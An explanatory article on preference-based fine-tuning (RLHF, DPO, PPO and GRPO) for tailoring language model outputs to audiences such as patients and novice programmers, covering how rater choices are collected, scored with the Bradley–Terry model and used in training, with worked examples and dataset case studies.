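# Preference-based fine-tuning for tailoring language model outputs to specific audiences

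## What preference tuning is and what counts as an audience

Preference-based fine-tuning, or preference tuning, changes how a language model writes by training it on choices between responses. A rater, either a person or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one and less likely to give answers like the other. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first uses the choices to train a scoring model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on them directly. Developers mostly use preference tuning to make general-purpose assistants more helpful and pleasant to use, but the choices can also come from a specific audience, such as patients or beginners in programming. The model then shifts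 towards what that audience likes.

### What there is to tune

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, which researchers write as π(y | x). During preference tuning they call the model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The possible responses to a question about a blood test include some that are curt, some that are kind and some that are full of units. Fine-tuning of any kind moves probability from some responses to others.

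After its initial training on web text, a model mostly continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the numbering of the year 2009. The standard first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers gather example responses in the form they want and train the model to imitate them, with the same next-token objective as before.

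*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from picking a different synonym, since both are tokens that fail to match the example. It also trains the model to imitate all the examples, including the bad ones.

A more basic problem for tailoring is that somebody has to write the examples. A patient who needs a test result explained can't write the explanation, but they can read two explanations and say which one they followed. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, call this the "I know it when I see it" logic of rating, and Lambert thinks it is one of the main reasons preference data works so well. Its limitation is that the patient can tell which answer was clearer but usually can't tell which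 was medically right.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed that tuning on comparisons can lead judges to prefer a model's summaries to the human-written examples it learned from. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts by imitating the posters' own summaries, then tuned some of them further on human choices between summaries. Judges preferred the output of a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred about 65% of the time after correcting for length. The judges had detailed instructions and a shared chat room with the researchers, so this is evidence about trained raters applying an agreed standard, not about how well an untrained audience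 judges.

### One question, two answers

A preference pair records a single choice between two responses to the same prompt, with one marked preferred and the other rejected. "Preferred" means only better than the other response. As Lambert points out, both responses can be correct, or both wrong.

A user might ask a model, "What does an HbA1c of 7.8% mean?" HbA1c is a blood test for diabetes that measures how much haemoglobin has glucose attached. According to *The A1C Test & Diabetes*, from the US government's diabetes institute (NIDDK), the result reflects average blood glucose over the past three months. A reading of 6.5% or above indicates diabetes. For some people with diabetes, staying below 7% reduces the risk of complications, but 7–8% may suit others, such as those prone to severe low blood sugar.

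Response A is plain and reassuring: "Your blood sugar over the past three months has been a little higher than most people with diabetes aim for. That's common, and your care team can help you bring it down."

Response B is technical: "This corresponds to an estimated average glucose of about 177 mg/dL. It exceeds the diagnostic threshold (6.5%) and the usual treatment target (below 7%), although 7–8% may be acceptable in long-standing diabetes or with severe hypoglycaemia." (The 177 lies between the 154 for 7% and the 183 for 8% in CDC's *A1C Test for Diabetes and Prediabetes*, from the US public health agency.)

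Suppose patients choose A over B 80% of the time and nurses choose A only 20% of the time. The figures and both responses are invented. The two groups want different things from an answer to the same question, and neither is mistaken. A model tuned on the patients' choices will become more likely to give answers like A, and one tuned on the nurses' choices will become more likely to give answers like B.

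### Raters, audience and everyone else

The audience is the people a model's outputs are meant for. They are often not the people whose choices were used to train it.

The best early account of the gap is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes whom InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was aligned to. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed the researchers' instructions to choose between responses. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, but the contractors could not see where a response would appear or who would read it. The customers' own users were another group, whose interests might differ from the customers'. For example, a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its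 platform, which those people may not want.

Forty people was not an unusually small group. In most of the work Kirk and colleagues surveyed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and in one large project 20 people contributed 80% of the feedback.

When the raters are not members of the audience, they can be asked to choose as they think the audience would, so that a contractor picks the answer a patient would like. Kirk and colleagues warn that raters may misapply another person's values, especially in moral judgements. Raters may also know less than the audience. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where most raters are non-experts but the users are experts, so tuning steers the model away from what its users need. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting choices from the users themselves during ordinary use. The raters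 then come from the audience, but some of them click carelessly, which the paper tries to estimate and filter out.

Other people are affected by the outputs without belonging to either group. Suppose that the patients who rated the HbA1c answers all had a diagnosis already. Someone without a diagnosis who has just opened a lab result at home types in the same question and gets something like response A, which never mentions that 7.8% is in the diabetic range. That is the most important fact for this reader, but the patients' choices would not have penalised leaving it out, because the patients all knew it. A family member reading over the patient's shoulder, or a doctor who has to correct a misunderstanding a week later, is also affected and had no say in the ratings.

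### What tailoring can change, and when it needs preference tuning

Much of the difference between the answers that audiences prefer is in delivery, which includes reading level, tone, amount of detail and how much knowledge the answer assumes. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) writes that experts want technical depth and exact terms with little background, while novices want accessible language that connects to things they know. Mondal and colleagues give a programming example, in which experts prefer concise debugging strategies and novices want the concepts explained in detail.

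Values and opinions can also vary between audiences, and these differences are harder to treat as a matter of presentation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter of respondents. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, since some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Some people wanted guardrails on what the model will say, while others wanted them removed. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so these are first thoughts, and leaving out a value doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it. Still, one set of model answers seems unlikely to please all of them.

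Much tailoring needs no training. If a developer can describe the audience ("explain this to a newly diagnosed patient, without jargon"), an instruction in the prompt may be enough, and is the obvious first step with a strong model. Mondal and colleagues, who built both prompted and fine-tuned systems, credit prompting with flexibility and low cost, since the same model can serve both nurses and patients. They recommend fine-tuning for smaller models that follow instructions less well, or when responses must be fast. Gârbacea adds that prompts guide a model's surface behaviour well but are less effective at changing how it reasons, and that a long history of someone's preferences may not fit in a prompt.

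Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the natural choice when good examples already exist. A hospital whose patients like its leaflets could train a model on them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which SFT on text from particular Reddit communities produced outputs that those communities preferred. Preference tuning is most useful when the audience can recognise what it wants but nobody can quite express it as an instruction or an example.

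### From a percentage to a score

Eighty per cent is a frequency. Training needs a number for each response that it can push up or down, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

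P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic or sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. For the patients, 0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so e^(−d) = 0.25 and the gap d is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A, which are 4 to 1 for the patients. The nurses' odds are 1 to 4, so their gap is about −1.39.

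Only the difference between scores matters, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the patients' choices exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. So we can't tell from the scores whether A is a good answer, or whether patients like A more than nurses like B.

The formula's assumptions also lead to predictions that real preferences may not match. Suppose patients choose a third response, C, over A 80% of the time. The gaps add up, so C should lead B by 2.77, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a win rate of 94%. If patients chose C over B only 60% of the time, no single set of scores would fit all three win rates. Preferences also sometimes form cycles. A patient might prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its completeness, and C to A because it is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes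 deciding different comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model rules them out, since one score can't be both higher and lower than another.

It also assumes that preferences are stable, since each response has a single score that doesn't change during a labelling session or from year to year. Lambert notes that preferences drift, even over a long labelling session, and Gârbacea that they change as novices gain expertise. A patient who chose A in the week of diagnosis may well want B a year later.

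The formula also has no term for who is choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions and says that real data often violates them. Fitting the model separately to patients and nurses can give each group its own scores. But pooling equal numbers of patients and nurses with opposite preferences, without recording who chose what, gives 50%, the same result as for people with no preference.

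How much this matters depends on what the model is meant to represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation, in which the score represents whatever criteria the raters applied to the particular responses they saw, without claiming that human values fall on a single scale. That interpretation seems right. A single scale may work well for one fairly uniform audience and one kind of question, but it becomes less plausible as the raters and questions grow more varied.

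A pair doesn't record why the rater chose as they did. The patient who picked A may have liked its warmth, its brevity or its lack of numbers, and finding out which takes many more pairs that vary these features separately. A single choice also doesn't show how strongly the rater felt. Some interfaces ask for a graded answer, on a scale of up to eight points in early work at Anthropic, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce it to a win or loss for training. Across many choices, the 80% preference for A yields a gap of 1.39, but that isn't quite a measure of strength of feeling either. The gap is the same whether every patient leans mildly towards A or four-fifths always choose A and the remaining fifth strongly dislike it.

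Kirk and colleagues observe that most interfaces also lack a way to reject both responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that raters can't separate what they personally like from what they think would be good for everyone, and that people often distinguish between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked. A patient who wants response A by default and B on request can't express this by picking one.

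## How an audience's choices become training pairs

To build a preference dataset, a developer selects prompts, generates candidate responses, shows two or more of them to a rater, records the rater's choice and filters out choices that look unreliable. The prompts and candidate responses limit what the developer can learn about the audience from these choices.

### From a prompt to a stored pair

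*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of turning choices into training pairs for Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

A language model drafted 1,146 of the prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. Many raters answered the same drafted prompts, so their answers show where people disagree. The raters wrote the other prompts themselves, which brings the data closer to what people ask in practice. The language model's instructions excluded physical health, mental health and politics, among other topics. That is a reasonable precaution for a public dataset, but a hospital would learn little from the drafted prompts about how patients like to have their test results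 explained.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight models, wrote four responses to each prompt. The rater picked one, and in 44% of comparisons also explained why. In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues turned each choice into three preference pairs by matching the chosen response with each of the other three. These pairs don't rank the three losing responses, so a close second and a distant last are both labeled "rejected".

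The raters had instructions to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. For tailoring, asking for personal opinion is usually better, as long as the raters belong to the audience.

A developer tailoring a model to an audience needs to know who made each choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models on topics of their own choosing. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's survey answers, so a developer can pull out the choices of, say, people who had never used a chatbot. This is impossible if the file records only a winner and a loser. The sample is mostly White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English,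 so some subgroups will be small.

PRISM's participants scored each response on a slider, and sorting the scores gives pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A participant's first message drew replies from up to four different models. Each later message drew two replies, both from the participant's favourite model. These later replies were more alike than the first ones, and their scores were closer together.

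### Why the candidates have to differ

A choice between two responses can reveal a preference for a feature only if the responses differ in that feature. If both explanations of an HbA1c result are full of units, patients can pick the less confusing one, but their choices won't show that they wanted no units at all.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens with values. In a survey separate from the dataset, they showed everyday prompts to nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the same five countries. Each person judged 20 of the 60 prompts. The options were the default Llama response and three others that the researchers picked to span one dimension of values. Most of the prompts covered two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic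 and physical security, to self-expression. For instance, a person who mentions a loss might want comfort that draws on their faith or comfort that leaves religion out.

People's preferences varied widely within every country. Twenty-one models then gave free-form answers to the same prompts in English, and a GPT-4o judge placed the answers on the same scales. Nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, and the range of their scores included only 41% of the human scores. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not reliably widen that range.

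The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because people chose among options designed to differ, while the models generated responses without that constraint. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so some of the spread between people must be chance. But the models' narrowness is clear even without the human scores. Averaged across models, four responses generated in the ordinary way to the same prompt included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

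Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

The way candidate responses were produced made a large difference to what a model could learn. The researchers took PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o choose the more traditional response to each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the results with SFT followed by DPO. When the candidates were ordinary samples from one model, the tuned model was more traditional than the original in 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The figure was 56% with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated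 candidates from a single model. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the outcome, the experiment shows that the data contained a learnable preference, but not that people with traditional values would like the result.

For patients, a developer would vary jargon, numbers and reassurance instead. Asking the model for "diverse" answers won't help with a difference nobody has thought of, so it helps to ask the audience first. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues had about 200 people in each country judge trial responses, describe a better one when none suited them, and write their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers used these answers to decide which dimensions to test.

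### Who or what makes the choice

Audience members' own choices are the most direct evidence of which responses they like, and researchers have collected them even from people who are hard to recruit, including people with intellectual disabilities. The main risk is that the members who take part differ from those who don't. Community Alignment's raters read responses in their own languages, but the task instructions were in English and the vendor screened raters for some English proficiency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may therefore not represent people who speak no English. A hospital could make a similar mistake by recruiting patients through a long online form, which would favour confident readers.

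Experts can choose on the audience's behalf. When the audience is patients, nurses would catch omissions that patients might miss, but nurses' choices reflect what they think patients want, and their own taste for precision may also affect those choices. It seems sensible to have nurses remove inaccurate candidates and patients choose among the rest.

Votes and usage logs cost little and come from real readers. But upvotes on a forum such as Reddit partly reflect who saw an answer early, and behaviour in a chat can be a poor guide to preference. A long conversation can mean that the model was interesting, or that it still hadn't answered the question. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later and had them talk with four models side by side. The model a participant wrote to first, or most, matched the one they said they preferred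 only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Simulated readers are language models that receive a description of a person and are meant to choose as that person would. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o received each participant's demographics and self-written statements. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read their own four conversations, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. The participants weren't perfectly consistent either, but their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, well above the simulator's accuracy.

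Across all participants, the simulated rankings were almost perfectly correlated with the human ones. So simulated readers seem useful for predicting which model a broad population would like, but much less useful for predicting one person's preferences. Audiences such as patients or novices fall between the two, and the experiment doesn't show how well simulation would work for them. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, with a simple prompt, so newer simulators may do better.

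Wu and Bodhwani (2026) explain in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* why a description is a weak basis for a choice. A label such as an age group or a country can define whose choices to collect, but people who share it still differ, and it doesn't explain why any of them holds a belief. The simulated participants in PRISM-X also raised different topics from the real ones. The simulated participants tended to raise generic debates such as universal basic income, while only the humans brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine. Simulating the people who write the prompts can therefore distort a dataset before anyone makes a choice.

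A developer can mix human and simulated choices. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this when simulation is less accurate for some people than for others. Three stronger models estimate how wrong each simulated choice is likely to be. The method then collects a limited number of human answers where the expected error is large, giving extra weight to people whom the simulator currently represents badly and to those who matter most to the application. With human answers for 20% of comparisons, the trained model closed 75–86% of the gap between training on simulated choices alone and training on correct ones. The "human" answers in this test were also synthetic, so real people's answers may not help as much.

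### Building pairs from conversation logs

A conversation log usually contains one response to each message, so it has no pairs of responses to compare. Mondal and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland developed Group Preference Alignment, which infers what each group of users wants and then writes the second response needed for each pair.

The researchers used 8,000 programming conversations from Microsoft Copilot, along with creative writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-4o labeled 5,800 of the programming conversations as novice and 2,200 as expert, based on how the programmers wrote. Its labels agreed well with one researcher's on a sample of 100. The researchers used location data to group the creative writing conversations, with 8,000 from the United States and 800 from China.

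GPT-4o then read each user's reaction to a response, such as thanks or a complaint, judged whether the user was satisfied, and wrote a short explanation of what the user had expected. For example, a programmer who replies "I already checked that" to a generic debugging tip probably wanted a deeper analysis. This judgment is better evidence than the length of a chat because it depends on what the user wrote. But users who leave without comment contribute no data, and the explanation of what a user expected is always GPT-4o's guess.

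Next, the model compared batches of these explanations from the two groups, one type of task at a time. It listed how they differed and scored each difference from 1 to 5. The aspects that scored above a threshold became a rubric, a written list of what each group prefers. If none did, the rubric stayed empty and the system did not tailor its answers for that type of task. Novices and experts differed strongly over specificity and error handling, but hardly at all over examples or visual aids, which a developer might have assumed only novices want.

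A language model writes the second response in each pair by following a rubric. If a novice liked the logged response, it becomes the preferred one, and the model writes the rejected one from the experts' rubric. If the novice disliked it, it becomes the rejected one, and the model writes the preferred one from the novices' rubric. In the first case, the method assumes that the novice would dislike the expert version, which nobody has shown. The researchers then trained a separate model for each group with DPO.

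GPT-4o judged the results by playing a member of the group. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ties make up most of the rest.

| Audience | Against the untuned model | Against a prompt naming the audience | Against the rubric used as a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmers | 71–26 | 71–28 | 63–37 |
| Expert programmers | 53–41 | 59–41 | 53–38 |
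| US writers | 55–27 | 77–22 | 86–14 |
| Chinese writers | 55–21 | 35–41 | 39–41 |

Fine-tuning improved on the untuned model for every group, but a one-line prompt did slightly better than fine-tuning for the Chinese writers. Mondal and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and recommend prompting with the rubric when logs are scarce. They also suggest that experts gained less because ordinary models already write for experts. That may be right, but the experts also had fewer than half as many conversations as the novices.

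The rubrics may also be a problem. Several items in the rubric for US and Chinese writers describe what "Western" and "Eastern" users want, a large generalisation from 800 conversations in one country. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this kind of leap from label to preference.

The bigger weakness is that GPT-4o inferred the users' satisfaction, explained it, wrote the rubrics and judged the outcome. If its inferences about what novices like are wrong, the same error will affect both the training data and the evaluation. The human check was small. Two novice and four expert programmers compared responses written for each level and mostly chose those written for their own level. Two people from India and two from the United States judged the writing, and nobody from China did. The results are a good reason to try the method, but they don't establish that 71% of novices would prefer the tuned model.

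### Choices translated from another language

Many languages have no large preference dataset, so developers translate one from another language. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) did this for a family of open-weight Hebrew models. They took the English pairs from the preference data for Tulu 3, an openly documented English-language training project. They then sampled 150,000 of these pairs and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter model, so that the data were half English and half Hebrew.

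For 15% of the dataset, they had their own model write a new response and GPT-4o judge whether it was better than the originally preferred one. They also used a few thousand synthetic pairs to teach the model specific habits, such as giving its own name instead of ChatGPT's and continuing in the user's language after reading a web page in another one. The final set had 260,000 examples. They don't mention any Hebrew-speaking raters in their account of how they made it.

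A translated pair records which response a person or model preferred in English. The choice often carries over, because a wrong answer is wrong in both languages. Preferences about tone, politeness and the right amount of explanation are less certain to carry over, and translation can make the better response clumsy. Some preferences make no sense in the new language. For the earlier SFT stage, Shmidman and colleagues left one dataset untranslated because it contained instructions such as writing in all capitals, and Hebrew has no capital letters.

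About three-quarters of the additional pretraining text was Hebrew, and this raised the 24-billion-parameter model's score on questions about Israel from 58.5% to 82.7%. But the model learned which answers to prefer largely from choices made elsewhere. Shmidman and colleagues didn't measure how much this matters. One way to find out would be to show Hebrew speakers a few hundred of the translated pairs and count how often they agree with the recorded choice.

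### Checking the choices

The order in which responses appear influences raters. In PRISM-X, where the order was random, each of the four positions would have won 25% of the time without this bias. People chose the last one 28.6% of the time and each of the others 23–24%. The simulated readers were far more biased, and those that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last only 7%. Random order stops this bias from favouring one kind of response, but the bias still adds noise. A developer who uses a model as rater can also ask it twice, reversing the order the second time, as Zhang and colleagues and Mondal and colleagues did.

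Length is harder to deal with. The odds that a PRISM-X participant would choose an opening response were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. This may partly reflect a real wish for detail and partly a habit of mistaking length for quality. PRISM had asked the models to stay within 50 words, both to keep length from influencing the ratings and to reduce rater fatigue. Under that limit, though, an expert who wants a three-paragraph answer can't choose one.

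Careless or tired raters make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose that 80% of patients prefer response A, but one click in ten goes to the wrong response. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. A simple test is to show a pair from the start of the session again near the end, with the two responses in reverse order. A rater who chooses differently the second time may be tired, sensitive to order or indifferent, and several repeats help to tell which.

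Zhang and colleagues used attention tests during a training phase. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. They removed anyone who failed two of these tests, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks. This filters out people who don't read the responses, but if the audience includes people who read with difficulty, it could also remove people the model is for.

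Disagreement between raters should be handled differently from carelessness. When only one person judges each pair, a mistake looks the same as a minority preference. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion divides, but showing that a dissenting choice was deliberate requires asking the same person repeatedly. Discarding everyone who disagrees with the majority would make the data look cleaner, but it would also remove part of the audience.

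Choices can also go out of date. PRISM-X showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that people's general wishes are fairly stable, but people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and the question did not test whether they would still choose the same responses.

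## How RLHF learns a score from the pairs and trains against it

For RLHF, developers start with SFT, so that the model already writes usable answers, and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model. They then collect an audience's choices between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write responses that get high scores.

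RLHF needs a reward model because the policy writes far more responses during training than people could read. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a learned score. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote a response and received a score about 256,000 times, which is more than a panel of patients could rate.

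### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from their SFT model. It could already process vocabulary, tone and sentence structure, so it only had to learn from the comparisons which of these mattered to the raters.

For each preference pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

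loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 1.39, the loss falls to 0.22, and if it trails by 1.39, the loss is 1.61. Wrong predictions also produce larger gradients. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.8 when the preferred response trails by 1.39 and 0.2 when it leads by 1.39.

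In the HbA1c example, 80% of patients chose the plain answer A and 20% chose the technical answer B. A gap of 1.39 gives an average loss of 0.50. Widening the gap to 3 would lower the loss for each patient who chose A, but it would raise the loss for each patient who chose B to 3.05 and the average to 0.65. The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula gave directly.

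The reward model can also score answers that no patient has compared, including answers to other questions, which a table of win rates cannot do. If it has learned that patients like plain words, it can score plainly worded answers about cholesterol higher, but it can just as easily apply a pattern it has learned wrongly.

Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank four to nine InstructGPT responses at a time. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning that it fitted those responses at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. A hospital would get much less information from 36 pairs in one patient's ranking than from 36 separate questions.

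### What the policy learns from

Once the reward model fits the choices, the reinforcement learning stage needs only prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 of them, with no human labels. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes similar answers more or less likely depending on the score. The policy never trains on the text of response A or response B. This is the main difference from DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs.

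So the patients' choices affect the policy only through the scores. If the reward model gives warm responses higher scores, the policy can learn to produce warm phrasings that weren't in any pair. But nothing at this stage will correct the reward model if it has learned to reward brevity when the patients were choosing warmth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy's responses also change as it trains, and may stop resembling the ones the raters compared.

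To limit this, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref. Each response the policy writes has one probability under the policy and another under the reference model. The divergence is the logarithm of the first divided by the second, averaged over many responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The setting β determines how much is subtracted from the average score for each unit of divergence.

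Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse into a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

### How β changes what patients get

The objective has an exact solution, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) and other papers use to analyse RLHF:

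π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives each 50% of the time, and A's score is 1.39 higher. At β = 1, the factor for A is four times the factor for B, so the policy gives A 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1 and A's share is about 94%. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about a million to one, and patients almost always get A.

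At β = 1, the penalty makes writing A 80% of the time the best choice. If A scores 1.39 and B scores 0, a policy that always writes A has an average reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 0.69, so its objective is 0.69. The untrained policy writes A half the time and has no penalty, so its objective is also 0.69. Writing A 80% of the time gives an average reward of 1.11 and a penalty of 0.19, for an objective of 0.92.

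The policy's 80% matches the patients' 80% only because β is 1 and the answers started out equally likely. If the reference model had written A only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise that to 31%. With a small β such as 0.1, practically nobody gets B, even though one patient in five preferred it.

Perfect training would end at these shares, but a real run may stop well short of them. The policy can also learn only from answers it writes. If the reference model writes something like A once in a thousand attempts, the policy may get too few examples to learn much, which is another reason to do SFT first. The value of β is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

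### One update with PPO

The formula for the optimum doesn't show how to change billions of weights, so early RLHF usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

Each update begins with the policy generating answers to a batch of prompts, 512 at a time for InstructGPT. Suppose one prompt is the HbA1c question and the reward model scores the answer 1.2. The software subtracts the KL penalty, 0.2 for this answer, leaving 1.0.

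Whether a reward of 1.0 is good depends on the prompt, since some questions are easy to answer well. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model, to predict the reward. If it predicted 0.6, the answer did 0.4 better than expected, a difference called the advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. In practice, the software applies the penalty and estimates the advantage at each token, although the reward model scores only the finished answer.

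A large update based on one batch can ruin a policy. To prevent this, PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. For an advantage Â, the quantity to maximise is:

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, as in InstructGPT, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering a bad token's by more than 20%. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that the random starting policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

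The policy then answers another batch of prompts, and the process repeats. Clipping limits how far the policy can move in one update. Thousands of small updates in the same direction can still add up to a very different model, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model over the whole run.

### How GRPO replaces the value model

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict a reward at every token when the reward model scores only the finished answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expected reward.

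Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the HbA1c question score 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipping. GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective instead of from each answer's reward, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

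GRPO needs more answers per prompt to make the average informative, and DeepSeek used 64 per question in its mathematics training. Lambert notes that GRPO reduces the number of large models in this part of training from three to two, the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics but also used it in the general preference training it describes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

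Comparing answers to the same question suits a reward model trained on comparisons. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences. Four answers with scores of 1.01, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.99 have the same advantages as the four above. If patients would find all four equally good, the policy is learning from noise in the reward model.

### InstructGPT and the people behind it

InstructGPT is long out of date, but Ouyang and colleagues described in unusual detail whose choices went into it. They applied the whole pipeline to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts with example responses for SFT and 33,000 prompts with rankings to train the reward model. All three policies shared one 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because training a larger one was less stable.

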